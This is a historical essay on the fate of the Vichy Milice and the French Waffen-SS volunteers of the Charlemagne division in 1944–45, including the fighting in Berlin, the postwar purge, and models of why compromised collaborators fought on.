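Two of the agents in his files show how the training worked. Étienne Delrieu, who knew about radio, learned Morse code and ciphers at a school in Welterod with nineteen other miliciens. He joined a team of four with a saboteur, a political agitator and a recruiter, but the Americans captured him before he had a mission. Maurice Frochot, an engineer, chose the Organisation technique over the Waffen-SS and trained as an agitator, learning to exploit quarrels between Resistance groups. When his school closed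 at the end of April 1945, he had money and false papers. He walked back to France, telling American patrols that he was a French worker on his way home, and reached Paris in June. The French arrested him near the Spanish border in August.

Berrardelli cannot tell whether Frochot was escaping from French justice or going to Spain to continue the struggle. Other agents' motives are also unclear. They risked execution, but their training kept them away from the Eastern Front for some months, and their false papers could help them disappear if they wanted to.

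### How the Milice's men were divided

In the autumn Darnand negotiated with Gottlob Berger, the SS general in charge of recruitment. They agreed that a third of the miliciens would go to the Waffen-SS, a third would go to German industry, and Darnand would keep the rest. The table gives the estimates that Berrardelli reports. The groups overlap because some men moved from one to another.

| Where they went | Number | How they came to be there |
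|---|---|---|
| Waffen-SS | 1,500 to 1,800 | Few volunteered, and officers pressed the others to sign |
| German factories | 500 to 2,000 | Mostly men too old or unfit to fight, and some who avoided it |
| Sigmaringen | About 500 | Posted with the commission |
| Heuberg camp | 700 to 1,000 | Unfit for fighting or factory work |
| Battalion in Italy | About 500 | Formed at Heuberg in March 1945 from men who could still serve |

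On 23 October Darnand told his men that everyone fit to bear arms had to join the SS, but that the SS would accept only volunteers. Between 50 and 100 volunteered. Officers then gave the others enlistment forms to sign, sometimes threatening them with a concentration camp. About 1,800 men went to the French SS unit that became Charlemagne, and about 300 soon came back because they refused to fight.

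The number of volunteers comes from a police report in one milicien's court file, and defendants had good reason to claim they were forced. Jean Mabire's popular history of the division describes a considerable number of volunteers, but Berrardelli distrusts it as romanticized. The 300 who returned are better evidence than either. They had fought the maquis and followed Darnand into Germany, but they still would not fight for Germany in German uniform. Their return also shows that a determined man could sometimes refuse.

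Others withdrew more quietly. André Delpech, a farmer who had fought in Haute-Savoie and the Limousin, reported sick at Ulm and went to work in a factory. The Milice had hoped to use its men in industry to supervise French workers, and several did become heads of French labour camps. Gaston Liétot, a 59-year-old royalist who feared Bolshevism, ran the chaplaincy's welfare service and started a library for the exiles at Ulm.

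The battalion in Italy was the last force Darnand commanded. Many of its members were in their fifties, about 200 were under twenty, and one was 64. In March Darnand offered the battalion to the Germans to fight Italian partisans, but German commanders were already negotiating with the partisans, so it kept order in the Valtellina, an Alpine valley. One company commander, Henri de Pous, did not fight partisans and helped supply a town with food. On 18 April communist partisans who did not know of the local truce clashed with the battalion, and 13 miliciens died. The rest surrendered with military honours on 29 April. Cointet argues that Darnand went to Italy mainly because he hoped to escape to South America.

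Most miliciens, then, went into exile more to hide than out of loyalty. They crossed the Rhine because they feared for themselves and their families, and once there they depended on Darnand and the Germans for food and shelter. Some probably still believed Germany would win, though a village priest who talked with one group that winter suspected that they feared it would lose and did not want to admit it. Very few chose to fight when they had a choice, which is better evidence of their motives.

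### The leaders' escape

The American crossing of the Rhine in March ended most of the exiles' remaining hopes. Céline had already left for Denmark, and many others had been privately planning to get away. Around Easter the exiles began to leave Sigmaringen for the south, and the Milice guard withdrew from the castle. The Germans took Pétain away early on 21 April. French troops entered the town the next day without a fight.

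None of the commission's members stayed to defend it. Déat hid in a monastery near Turin under a false name, and Bridoux eventually reached Spain. The British arrested Darnand in northern Italy in June, and a firing squad shot him in October after a short trial. French firing squads also shot Luchaire in 1946 and Brinon in 1947. These men had worked for Germany longer than almost anyone else in France, but at the end they tried to save themselves, as more cautious collaborators had a year earlier.

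Laval flew to Barcelona, but Franco, under pressure from de Gaulle, sent him to Austria, where the Americans handed him over to the French. Pétain entered Switzerland on 24 April and gave himself up to the French at the border two days later. Courts sentenced both men to death. De Gaulle commuted Pétain's sentence, and a firing squad shot Laval on 15 October.

Klünemann (2016), in *Nur eine tragikomische Episode?*, links Pétain's reprieve to his refusal to cooperate at Sigmaringen, which later helped his admirers present him as an honourable man whom worse men had compromised. But Laval also refused to cooperate and was not spared. Pétain's age and his record at Verdun seem to have mattered more. Klünemann is more persuasive when he objects to treating the whole exile as a farce. The commission's members had promoted antisemitism and an authoritarian state since the 1930s, so they were already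 extreme before defeat neared. At Sigmaringen they were no longer surrounded by the more moderate men who had served Vichy with them.

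## The Western SS volunteers who fought in Berlin

On 24 April 1945, the day Pétain crossed into Switzerland, a convoy of French SS men drove into Berlin, which the Soviet army had almost surrounded. They belonged to Charlemagne, the Waffen-SS unit that had taken in many of the Milice's men the previous autumn. Most of Charlemagne's soldiers had never asked to join the SS, and by April most of them were dead, captured or scattered. The men in the convoy are important because they had turned down their commander's offer of a way to stop fighting.

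### How the SS assembled Charlemagne

In the summer of 1944, Frenchmen were serving in many parts of the German forces. The LVF was hunting partisans behind the front in Belarus. The first French unit of the Waffen-SS, an assault brigade (*Sturmbrigade*) of about 1,600 men, fought the Red Army in Galicia that August and lost 137 dead and 669 wounded, about half its strength. Other Frenchmen drove lorries for the NSKK, the Nazi Party's motor corps, or served in the German navy. In September the SS began to merge them all into one brigade.

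The SS called the brigade a division from 10 February 1945. One breakdown of its strength that month gives 7,340 men.

| Where they came from | Men | Share | What they had first joined to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milice | 2,500 | 34% | Fight the Resistance in France |
| NSKK | 2,000 | 27% | Drive and guard German transport |
| LVF | 1,200 | 16% | Fight the Soviet Union in German army uniform |
| Sturmbrigade | 1,000 | 14% | Fight in the Waffen-SS |
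| Navy and naval police | 640 | 9% | Crew ships or guard dockyards |

These numbers are rounded, and the figure for the Milice is the least certain. Laurent's *33. Waffen-Grenadier-Division der SS Charlemagne (französische Nr. 1)* (2010) gives 2,000 francs-gardes, and Berrardelli's estimate is lower still, at 1,500 to 1,800. The higher count may include miliciens who had already joined the Sturmbrigade in 1943.

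Only the men of the LVF and the Sturmbrigade, about 30 per cent of the division, had originally volunteered for the Eastern Front. The rest had signed up for other service and ended up in the SS when Germany lost France or ran short of infantry.

The LVF's men had little say in their transfer to the Waffen-SS. According to an unsigned, openly admiring article about the division on the website Weapons and Warfare, the German high command ordered in the spring of 1944 that all foreigners in the army move to the Waffen-SS. The attempt on Hitler's life in July sped this up, and Germany then disbanded the LVF. A few dozen men refused, some because they objected to the SS as pagan, others because they were worn out or thought the war was lost. The command also used the transfer to get rid of 180 men it considered undesirable.

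Only a few dozen legionnaires refused the order, but many others were already gone when it came. Chemins de mémoire's *The files of the LVF and the Légion tricolore* puts the number of Frenchmen who fought in the LVF at about 6,000, and Barbier (2023), in *Les volontaires français décédés sous l’uniforme allemand*, gives 10,000 members. At most a fifth of them reached Charlemagne. The rest had died, gone home with wounds or left for other reasons.

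Whether sailors and drivers joined could depend on their officers. Some units stayed at their own training grounds because their leaders let them. The miliciens mostly joined under pressure from their leaders, as the forms they signed at Ulm show.

Some men also came back after leaving honourably. Eugène Vaulot, a heating engineer's apprentice from Paris, joined the LVF at eighteen, and wounds left him partly disabled. He was out of the legion by 1943 with an Iron Cross, yet he later served in Charlemagne and died in Berlin at 21. Vaulot returned without being pressed, but he was hardly typical of the 7,340.

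### Pomerania

The division trained through the winter at Wildflecken, a camp in Franconia, with too little food and clothing. Its nominal commander was Edgar Puaud, a French colonel who had led the LVF. Gustav Krukenberg, a German SS general in his late fifties, held the real authority.

In the second half of February, the SS sent the division by train to Pomerania, on the Baltic coast, where the Red Army was about to break through. The first men arrived at Hammerstein on 22 February. They had no tanks, heavy weapons or radios, and Weapons and Warfare reports that another unit had taken their assault rifles. Soviet troops attacked them three days later. Companies lost touch with one another and fought alone as they fell back. In this first engagement the division lost about a third of its men, including 500 dead.

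The survivors regrouped at Belgard, now Białogard in Poland. Officers put the freshest and most experienced men into one regiment and the tired ones into a reserve regiment of about 3,000. Soviet forces caught the reserve regiment on open ground in early March and destroyed it. Puaud died or disappeared with his men. A smaller group under Krukenberg escaped west, partly by sea.

Weapons and Warfare describes the 3,000 as massacred by Soviet tanks, but it also says that men hid in the woods for days and finished the war as prisoners, so they cannot all have died on the plain. There seems to be no reliable count of Charlemagne's dead. Barbier, citing recent work, gives 8,000 deaths for the LVF and the French SS over the whole war. With the Milice's losses added, he puts the dead at about a third of all the French who fought for Germany.

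By early April Krukenberg had only about 700 men around Neustrelitz, some 100 kilometres north of Berlin. The Germans planned to rebuild the division with just one infantry regiment, and even that would have needed the training battalion from Wildflecken.

### Krukenberg's choice

In early April Krukenberg let these men choose. Those who no longer wanted to fight could join a construction battalion, and about 400 did. Between 300 and 350 stayed on as combat troops. (The two groups add up to slightly more than 700, so at least one of these numbers is loose.)

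By the usual estimate, about 300 men went on to Berlin. They were 4 per cent of the division that had gone to Pomerania, about 43 per cent of the men still with Krukenberg, and about 1 per cent of the 30,000 Frenchmen who, by Barbier's figure, fought for Germany at some point in the war.

The 4 per cent figure makes the men who fought on seem rarer than they were, because it includes thousands of comrades who were dead, captured or in hospital and never had the choice, and others who were still at Wildflecken. The 43 per cent figure probably makes them seem more common than they were. Krukenberg's survivors came largely from the regiment of fresh, experienced men, and the tired men of the reserve regiment were gone. If exhausted men were less willing to continue, the Soviet tanks had raised the share of willing men by removing the exhausted ones, without changing anyone's mind.

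Still, this was a more genuine choice than the miliciens had been given at Ulm. More than half of Krukenberg's men took the offer, which they would hardly have done if accepting it had been dangerous. But they could not go home, since a construction battalion was still part of the German war effort and might have to dig ditches in the path of the Red Army.

Those who chose in early April to fight did not yet know that they would be going to Berlin. On the night of 23 to 24 April, Krukenberg received orders to bring a French battalion to the capital. According to a popular history article by Miskimon, Krukenberg woke Henri Fenet, the battalion's 25-year-old commander, had the men assemble and asked for volunteers for what would be their last battle. Most wanted to go, but he took only 90 because he had just two half-tracks and three heavy lorries.

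Miskimon's estimate is far below the usual 300 or more, and other estimates run from about 100 to 400. Weapons and Warfare reports that the convoy lost three vehicles on the way, which would have been more than half of Miskimon's five, so the convoy was probably larger than he thinks. The battalion's part in the fighting also fits the higher figure better. But if he is right that transport set the limit, more men would have gone had there been enough lorries, and the number who reached Berlin understates how many were willing.

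The volunteers had better alternatives to fighting in late April than they had had in Pomerania. The British and Americans were approaching from the west, and the roads west were still open. Some of the French SS men who stayed in the north surrendered to the British. A man who cared only about saving himself would have had little reason to get into one of Krukenberg's lorries to Berlin.

While the battalion was assembling, a black Mercedes carrying Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, drove past. The officers stood to attention, but he did not stop. He had just come from a secret meeting in Lübeck, where he had tried to offer Germany's surrender to the Western Allies.

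### The fighting in Berlin

The convoy drove along forest back roads and entered Berlin from the west. German troops going the other way shouted that the Frenchmen were heading in the wrong direction, or tapped their foreheads. The convoy reached the Olympic stadium at ten that night. Krukenberg took over the defence of the city's south-eastern sector with the French battalion, what remained of the SS division Nordland and whoever else the garrison could spare.

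On 26 April the French attacked in Neukölln, a district in the south-east, with the support of a few heavy tanks. They ran into an ambush and lost about half of their men there on the first day. After that they mostly defended. They held the town hall, then fell back towards Hermannplatz, fighting beside boys of the Hitler Youth. By 28 April they were in the government quarter around Hitler's Chancellery, and Krukenberg was commanding from a carriage in an underground station.

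Their main weapon against tanks was the Panzerfaust, a cheap, single-shot rocket launcher that one man could fire at close range. It suited a ruined city, where a soldier could wait in a cellar until a tank was a few metres away. Even so, the claimed numbers of destroyed tanks are high. By one account, the defenders of the south-east had destroyed 108 Soviet tanks by 28 April. Fenet's men reportedly destroyed about half of these, and 21 more by the evening of the 30th, for a total of about 75. Weapons and Warfare gives their total as 62 and calls the figure official.

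If the battalion's 300 men destroyed 62 tanks, that would be about one for every five soldiers. This is possible, but nobody had time to check. Two men may each have counted the same tank, and Soviet crews could repair some of those that were hit. Vaulot claimed eight, two in Neukölln and six near the Chancellery, and his commander, Krukenberg, gave him the Knight's Cross on 29 April. The medal is evidence only that Krukenberg believed him or wanted to encourage the others. Only street-by-street records of Soviet losses could settle how many tanks the battalion destroyed.

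Frenchmen were among the last troops near Hitler's bunker, along with Germans, Scandinavians, Latvians and a few Spaniards. Popular histories often call the French Hitler's last defenders, but in the version at Weapons and Warfare, Fenet and his men reached the bunker itself only on the morning of 2 May, two days after Hitler's suicide. They hoped to find a last centre of resistance there, but the battle was almost over.

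On the night of 1 May, Krukenberg told the survivors to split into small groups and break out. About thirty Frenchmen were left together, and most of them surrendered to Soviet troops near the Potsdamer station. Krukenberg hid in a flat for a week before giving himself up, and spent eleven years in prison. Accounts of Fenet's capture differ, but Soviet troops more likely captured him in Berlin. One account says he surrendered to the British near Wismar, on the Baltic coast, but that is some 200 kilometres from Berlin and he had a bullet wound in the foot.

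The men's decision to go to Berlin is stronger evidence of commitment than their fighting there. After the first day or two they had almost no way out, and surrendering to the Red Army in SS uniform was dangerous, so a man who changed his mind on 27 April would probably still have had to fight.

### The Danes, Norwegians and Dutch of Nordland

Charlemagne fought in Berlin as part of the Nordland division. Germans and ethnic Germans from Romania made up most of Nordland even when it was new, though many accounts describe it as Scandinavian. Its two infantry regiments, Norge and Danmark, took their names from their Norwegian and Danish volunteers. Some Dutchmen served with them, though most Dutch SS men were in a separate unit. By late April each regiment was down to roughly the size of a battalion, and Germans had replaced many of the Scandinavian dead. The Western Europeans among them may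 have numbered a few hundred, but no good count seems to exist.

The Nordland Division had been fighting on the Oder and fell back into Berlin with its corps. Unlike the French, its Danish volunteers were not offered the choice of labour duty instead of combat, so their presence in the city is weaker evidence of what they wanted.

Not all of them had joined the SS freely. Miskimon describes a group of Danes whom recruiters had promised political and athletic training in Germany, and 500 Flemish factory workers who thought they were going to better-paid jobs in Poland. Others joined for regular meals or to escape prosecution. One Norwegian volunteer, Asbjørn Narmo, said he had wanted only to help the Finns against the Soviet Union. A man could therefore join the SS without much enthusiasm for Germany and, three years later, be in a unit he could not easily leave.

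Fear of the enemy also played a part. In Hungary in March 1945, a German SS officer fought beside a battalion of the Danmark regiment that was separated from Nordland. During the retreat, he saw several officers, some from that battalion, shoot themselves because they could go no further. Fighting on may have seemed to such men the least bad way to avoid capture.

Foreign SS units were not especially loyal as a rule. The Bosnian division Handschar had lost thousands of men to desertion by the end of 1944, and the Germans soon broke it up. Its men could walk home, while a Dane on the Oder or a Frenchman in Pomerania would have had to cross most of Germany. The contrast therefore doesn't show that the western volunteers believed more strongly in the cause.

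Miskimon nevertheless writes that the men of both Charlemagne and Nordland fought to the death because they were fiercely anti-Bolshevik, and that they were not ardent Nazis. He offers no evidence for the second claim, which a veteran would want people to believe. In the same article he warns that SS men wrote most of the first-hand accounts and often used them to justify their service as patriotism.

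### The killing of prisoners at Karlstein

Some of the French SS men who did not go to Berlin retreated south into Bavaria, where part of the Wildflecken contingent joined a German SS division and fought the Americans. On 8 May 1945, the day Germany capitulated, soldiers of the French 2nd Armoured Division shot twelve French SS prisoners without trial at Karlstein, near the Austrian border. The Americans had captured the men and handed them over.

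Shooting the prisoners without trial was a crime, whoever gave the order. Most accounts hold General Philippe Leclerc, who commanded the French division, responsible for the order. Weapons and Warfare, in a caption to a photograph of the prisoners, says instead that the soldiers acted "under orders from Paris", but gives no evidence. The caption also notes that the French soldiers wore American uniforms. Admirers of the prisoners' SS division often mention this to suggest that both sides had served a foreign army.

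The killings show that a Frenchman in SS uniform had reason to fear capture by his own countrymen, but they cannot explain why anyone fought in Berlin, because the battle had ended six days earlier. He might also have survived capture. After Fenet returned to France, a court sentenced him in 1949 to twenty years of forced labour, but he was free in 1959 and lived until 2002.

### Where the story comes from

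The French SS division Charlemagne has left almost no official papers. Its catalogue entry in Germany's federal archives, the Bundesarchiv's *33. Waffen-Grenadier-Division der SS "Charlemagne" (französische Nr. 1)*, lists six files, or ten centimetres of shelf, all containing post-war writings. According to Weapons and Warfare, the division's records were hidden with a Bavarian farmer, who destroyed them in late April as the Americans approached.

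Historians can still use the papers of the army group above the unit, lists of medals and reports of individual losses. These can help with dates and deaths but are unlikely to show why a private volunteered on a particular morning. For that, people have mostly relied on veterans and writers who admired them. Even the reading list in the federal archives' entry includes several books by Jean Mabire, whom Berrardelli considers a romancer. It also includes one by "Saint-Loup", the pen name of Marc Augier, who had served in the LVF.

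Admiration for the volunteers affects even small details in Weapons and Warfare. It attributes the frequent desertions that winter to the men's eagerness to get to the front sooner. That may be true of some, but soldiers also desert because they are cold, hungry and on the losing side, and the article leaves out these reasons.

The backgrounds of the men who went to Berlin are similarly uncertain. Their battalion came from Charlemagne's 57th Regiment. Weapons and Warfare says this regiment was mainly Sturmbrigade men, while other accounts say it was built around the LVF. The first version fits Fenet, who had moved from the Milice to the Sturmbrigade. If it is right, a disproportionate share of the Berlin volunteers had chosen the SS before the Normandy landings, and relatively few had been pushed into it at Ulm. But officers mixed the units after Pomerania, so a soldier's regiment is weak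 evidence of where he had served before.

The main study of the veterans' own writings is *The French who fought for Hitler* (2010) by Carrard, a literary scholar at Dartmouth College. It examines how they justify their decisions to enlist, to fight to the end, and to write about it afterwards. Carrard finds a bitter, unrepentant kind of memory that he calls "outcast memory". These men had lost the war and, unlike most veterans, could not expect their country to honour their service.

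In his conclusion, Carrard calls the French volunteers the "unlikable vanquished". Readers are usually willing to hear the defeated side when they think its cause was worthy, as with the peoples Spain conquered in the Americas. But the public still associates the French volunteers with the Nazi regime, so those who wrote memoirs were defending themselves as well as remembering. Carrard also checks the memoirs, including their accounts of Berlin, against other evidence. The publisher of the French edition, *« Nous avons combattu pour Hitler »*, describes the accounts as sometimes truthful and sometimes false.

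Carrard's work is consistent with the veterans telling the truth about their motives, since a man can be unrepentant because he really believed in what he was doing. Pierre Rostaing, who fought in Berlin, called his memoir *Le Prix d'un serment*, "The Price of an Oath", and he may well have seen it that way in 1945. But keeping an oath is also about the most respectable reason an SS veteran could give. It would have been harder to write that he had nowhere to go, or that he got into the lorry because his friends did, so such admissions deserve more weight than declarations of loyalty when they appear.

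The memoirs also come from an unusual group. Several of the best-known authors were never in Berlin. Léon Degrelle led Belgian troops and escaped to Spain, and Soviet soldiers had already captured Christian de La Mazière in Pomerania. The men who fought in Berlin and survived had a dramatic story and far-right readers who wanted it. The 400 or so who chose the construction battalion had much less reason to publish, although their accounts would be just as useful for understanding why the others fought on.

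## The view that their crimes left them no way back

The simplest explanation of the hard core is that its members saw nothing to gain by changing sides. A man who had tortured prisoners or served in a firing squad expected to be punished if Germany lost, even if he changed sides first. His less compromised colleagues could still gain something by leaving, and as they left, men like him made up a growing share of those who remained.

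This explanation holds even if collaborators neither expected nor wanted a German victory. It fits Berrardelli's view that fear of revenge drove the Toulouse convoy out of France. It also shows how the same bad news could have opposite effects. Resistance threats made the judges of Vichy's special sections cautious, while Milice chiefs received worse threats and carried on. A career judge could still gain some favor with the winning side, which was probably impossible for a Milice chief with known victims.

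Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, thought that having no way back made people fight harder. On 2 March 1943, a month after the surrender at Stalingrad, he described a conversation with Hermann Göring in his diary and wrote that the regime had gone so far, above all against the Jews, that it could no longer escape the consequences. He considered this a good thing because he thought experience showed that a movement and a people who had broken down the bridges behind them fought with fewer reservations than those who could still retreat.

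Holocaust Controversies' *Goebbels, Total War and Extermination, December 1942 to October 1943* (2015) describes numerous remarks from late 1942 onwards in which Goebbels returned to this theme, presenting the struggle against the Jews as total and half-measures as impossible. The decisions to exterminate them came earlier, as the article notes. Goebbels therefore seems to have found a use for the murders after the fact, and his remarks don't show that the regime committed them to leave itself no way back.

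Goebbels's diary for January to March 1943 is weak evidence that he was right about the effect of having no way back. He meant his diaries for publication, and less than two weeks before this entry he had asked a Berlin audience whether it wanted total war. He also treated the German people as if they were in the same position as the leaders who had ordered the murders. In April 1945 more than 300,000 German soldiers surrendered to the Americans in the Ruhr, and most of them evidently thought they still had a way back.

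### Acts and threats

A collaborator might have no way back because of his own crimes or because of his enemies' threats. Those who threatened miliciens with the firing squad on the BBC could have withdrawn the threat, limited it to the chiefs or offered terms to anyone who deserted by a certain date. But nobody could undo the murder of Victor and Hélène Basch, and even if de Gaulle had pardoned Joseph Lécussan for his part in it, the Basches' friends would have remembered what he did.

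A crime leaves someone no way back only if people know he committed it. The judges in Darnand's courts martial were anonymous, which protected them from the Resistance at the time but also suggests that they had not given up on a life after the war. If a crime has only one witness, the person who committed it still has a way back while the witness stays silent, and so has a reason to kill the witness.

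The idea of burning one's bridges entered the theory of strategy largely through the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that a commander can gain by cutting off his own retreat in view of the enemy, who must then choose between giving way and fighting desperate men who can't withdraw. Schelling borrowed an example from Xenophon, whose Greek soldiers once had an impassable ravine behind them and Persians in front. Xenophon wanted his men to see that only victory could save them, and the enemy to think it could retreat easily in every direction.

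The Milice's crimes could not influence the Allies in this way, since the desperation of local miliciens was not going to keep American troops out of Lyon. The crimes may have influenced the Germans, who began to arm the Milice soon after Darnand took his SS commission. The Germans had other reasons for doing so, but Darnand was safer to arm because an SS officer could not easily go over to de Gaulle.

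Leaders can also deliberately implicate their followers in crimes so that they cannot turn back. In October 1943 Himmler told the Nazi Party's regional chiefs in Posen that the SS was killing the Jews, including the women and children. Many historians think he wanted to make the chiefs accomplices, so that none could later claim ignorance. There seems to be no comparable evidence that Darnand set out to compromise his men, and the secrecy of the courts martial suggests that he did not.

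### The choice in numbers

People may stay with a losing side to the end if leaving would also harm them. If they simply backed whoever they expected to win, hardly anyone would stay.

Let *p* be the chance that Germany wins, *V* the gain to a man who has stayed if it does, *S* the penalty for staying and losing, and *D* the penalty he suffers after defecting. All four are the man's own estimates, which may be badly wrong. Staying is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*S*, and defecting is worth −*D*. Rearranging these, staying is better when

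*p*(*V* + *S*) > *S* − *D*.

The left side is the chance of a German victory multiplied by what that victory would be worth to him, including the punishment he would avoid. The right side is how much defecting would reduce his punishment. Suppose Germany has a 5 per cent chance of winning (*p* = 0.05) and *V* = 10 for everyone. The penalties below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

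| | Minor member | Known killer |
|---|---|---|
| *S*, penalty for staying and losing | 20 | 100 |
| *D*, penalty after defecting | 2 | 100 |
| *p*(*V* + *S*) | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| *S* − *D* | 18 | 0 |
| Value of staying | −18.5 | −94.5 |
| Value of defecting | −2 | −100 |
| Better choice | Leave | Stay |

The minor member has reason to leave as soon as he puts Germany's chances below 60 per cent, while the killer has reason to stay as long as Germany has any chance at all. The killer may stay without being confident or loyal, because staying looks terrible to him but slightly better than leaving.

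That difference is so small that the killer would leave if he thought defecting would reduce his punishment from 100 to 94. The argument therefore depends on his believing that defecting would barely reduce his punishment.

The calculation also assumes that a defector is treated the same whoever wins, although a victorious Germany would probably have shot a deserter from the Milice, while the Allies might have rewarded him. This hardly changes the result for the minor member, because the chance of a German victory is only 5%. Even if he would lose 100 as a deserter under a German victory, his expected loss from defecting is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 2 = 6.9, still much less than the 18.5 he expects to lose by staying. The threat of German punishment mattered more in early 1943, when a German victory seemed more likely. It also mattered to anyone who feared that the Germans would catch him that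 week, whatever happened in the war.

A more serious omission is that the killer could hide. If he had an even chance of never being found, his loss would be 50 on average, which is far better than either figure in the table. Paul Touvier, who chose the seven Jewish prisoners shot at Rillieux, hid from the authorities for decades. A court sentenced him to life imprisonment in 1994, and he died two years later, according to HistoryNet. Fear of punishment therefore explains hiding better than it explains fighting on. Many of the miliciens who fled to Germany were partly hiding too, and most of them tried to avoid the front once they got there.

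### When another crime costs nothing

The threat of a heavier penalty can discourage a criminal from committing a worse crime. Economists call this marginal deterrence, and it fails when the lesser crime already carries the heaviest penalty. Montesquieu gave the classic example in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), where he wrote that robbers in Russia always murdered their victims, because robbery and murder carried the same punishment and the dead could not report them.

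A milicien who expected a firing squad for one murder risked nothing more by committing a second. The BBC's threat made this worse because it covered all miliciens. Someone who took it literally could expect to die for having joined, whatever he did or refused to do afterwards. A threat to shoot only the torturers would have frightened fewer people but given the others a reason not to torture.

The view that their crimes left them no way back helps explain why collaborators lost restraint, but it can't explain why any of them wanted to kill more. Killing Jean Zay in June 1944 may not have added to the punishment the Milice already faced, but it also did nothing to save the men who drove him into the wood. They or their superiors must have wanted him dead for some other reason, such as hatred or revenge. The same is true of the killing of the Jews of Saint-Amand. A man may also come to approve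 of killing because he has already killed, but then his belief that killing is right is part of the explanation.

Not every killer had given up on his future. Touvier's reasons for sparing the one non-Jewish prisoner at Rillieux are uncertain, but he may have thought that sparing a résistant would help him after a German defeat. If so, he believed he could still save himself, and judged that killing Jews would hurt his chances less than killing a résistant.

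Having no way back also can't explain a person's first crime, because they still had one before committing it. As Germany's chances fell, people who had committed no crimes should have become more careful to avoid them. Yet many people joined the Milice very late. Vandenhelsken (2020), in *Miliciens et miliciennes en sortie de guerre*, examined the files of 113 people tried for Milice membership by the court for the Paris area. By their own account, 64 had joined in 1944 and only ten in 1943, with no date for the other 39. Most of them lived in the northern zone, where the Milice could not recruit before January 1944, which accounts for much of the imbalance. But enrolment rose most in March and April, when an Allied landing was widely expected.

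Fifteen of the 100 men in the group said they had joined to avoid being sent to work in Germany. Vandenhelsken adds that Milice chiefs pressed young men who had received call-up papers to join if they wanted to escape the labour service. Defendants had an obvious interest in giving this explanation, but a twenty-year-old could well have thought about being sent to Germany the next month and very little about a trial a year later. If so, he did not join after weighing the risk of punishment, but he may still have weighed it in his later choices.

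### Gambling for resurrection

A leader who is losing a war may prolong it because ending it would ruin him personally. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Economists use the same term for insolvent banks that make very risky loans in the hope of becoming solvent again.

The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke set out a formal version of this argument in 1994. In their model, voters cannot tell whether a leader had good reasons for fighting, so they judge him by the result and remove him if the war goes badly. The threat of removal may discourage a leader from starting a foolish war. But once a war is going badly, he expects to lose office anyway, and further losses fall mostly on other people.

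Suppose a country can accept a peace in which it loses 40, or take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 90 per cent chance of losing 100. It would lose 89 on average by gambling, so it should accept the peace. But if its leader expects a personal penalty of 100 for any defeat, large or small, he would lose 100 by accepting the peace and only 89 on average by gambling, so he will keep fighting.

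Hein Goemans applied a similar idea to the First World War in *War and Punishment* (2000). He argued that democratic leaders who lose a war usually lose only office, while harsh dictators can often survive a modest defeat by repressing their opponents. Leaders of regimes in between, such as imperial Germany, risk exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat, so they have little to gain from accepting one. Goemans used this to explain why Germany's leaders increased their demands when their military prospects worsened.

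Hitler's regime was much more repressive than the Kaiser's, but it could hardly hope for a modest defeat because the Allies had demanded unconditional surrender since January 1943. The Ardennes offensive fits the idea well, because Germany used some of its last reserves on an attack with little chance of success when the alternative was to lose more slowly.

The idea of a last gamble applies to very few French collaborationists, because a gamble has to offer some chance of changing the result. Doriot's plan to reconquer France with French prisoners of war was far-fetched, but it was at least meant to do that. Staying in the Milice could be a bet on a German victory, but a franc-garde had no influence over the war, and shooting prisoners outside Lyon could not improve Germany's chances.

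### What members could expect in 1944

By the spring of 1944 miliciens had good reason to expect death if their enemies caught them, and the BBC was telling them so every day. Resistance groups had been killing miliciens since April 1943. In April 1944 young résistants killed the Milice chief at Voiron, near Grenoble, and his family. De Gaulle wrote in his war memoirs that résistants killed 6,675 people without a regular trial during the maquis fighting before the Liberation. Not all of them were miliciens.

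De Gaulle's committee in Algiers was meanwhile preparing trials. It created a purge commission in August 1943 and a special military tribunal in October. The tribunal sentenced Pierre Pucheu, a former Vichy interior minister, to death, although he had come to North Africa to join the Allied side. A firing squad shot him in March 1944. Leading collaborationists certainly knew about the executions in Algiers, which had prompted the German ambassador to propose executing Mandel, but a part-time milicien in a market town may have known much less.

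An ordinance of 26 June 1944 provided for special courts in each department to try collaborators, mainly under the pre-war treason law. The penalty under Article 75 of that law was death or hard labour. De Gaulle's government issued a further ordinance, dissolving the Milice, on 9 August (Vandenhelsken misdates it to 9 June), so it could hardly have influenced anyone before the final weeks.

The new government created a milder offence, "national unworthiness", only on 26 August, eight days after the Toulouse convoy had set out. Its penalty was a loss of civil and professional rights, which was suitable for people who had joined a disgraceful organisation but done little in it, as many miliciens had. Anyone who had tried before then to find out what a minor member could be charged with would have found mostly treason.

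These men may not have studied legal ordinances. Many probably feared their neighbours, who knew what they had done regardless of the law, more than any court.

### What the purge brought

Collaborators were in the most danger in the first weeks after the Liberation. On 19 August 1944 the miliciens in Annecy surrendered to the Resistance. A court martial at Le Grand-Bornand, a mountain village nearby, tried 97 of them and acquitted 21. Firing squads shot the other 76 on 24 August.

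Nine days later, a court martial in Grenoble sent six of ten captured miliciens to the firing squad. A correspondent of the London *Times*, quoted by Executed Today, a website on the history of executions, estimated that at least 4,000 people stood in the wind and rain to cheer. Before the shooting, the local Liberation Committee complained over a loudspeaker that the court had been too weak, and promised to change its membership so that it would not spare anyone like the other four again. *Life* magazine's John Osborne, who saw the ten in the dock, wrote that they were all underlings and looked so young and wretched that he wanted to cry.

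Executed Today calls the Grenoble court the first court martial to sit in liberated France, but the one at Le Grand-Bornand was earlier. The Grenoble committee wanted all miliciens treated as equally guilty, but the judges in both places spared some men.

De Gaulle put the number of people killed without a regular trial at 10,842, including 4,167 after the Liberation. HistoryNet gives a similar total of about 10,000, from the historian Ian Ousby, but adds that most of the dead were members of the Milice. That share seems too high, because it would mean more than 5,000 dead miliciens at a time when thousands of the most exposed had fled and many names on the lists belonged to people who had never taken part. The victims also included suspected informers, local officials and people with private enemies.

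The regular courts executed far fewer people. They sentenced 6,763 to death, 3,910 of them in their absence, and firing squads shot 791. Military courts executed several hundred more. Investigators opened about 300,000 cases in all and closed more than half without charges.

The table's penalty of 100 was about right for Darnand, who never had much chance of being among those spared. The High Court tried him in a single day, on 3 October 1945. According to Vandenhelsken, the result was never in doubt, and only one witness appeared for the defence, Raymond Bruckberger, a Dominican priest who had fought beside Darnand and later became a chaplain to the Resistance. Darnand wrote to de Gaulle to ask for mercy for his men, not for himself, and a firing squad shot him on 10 October.

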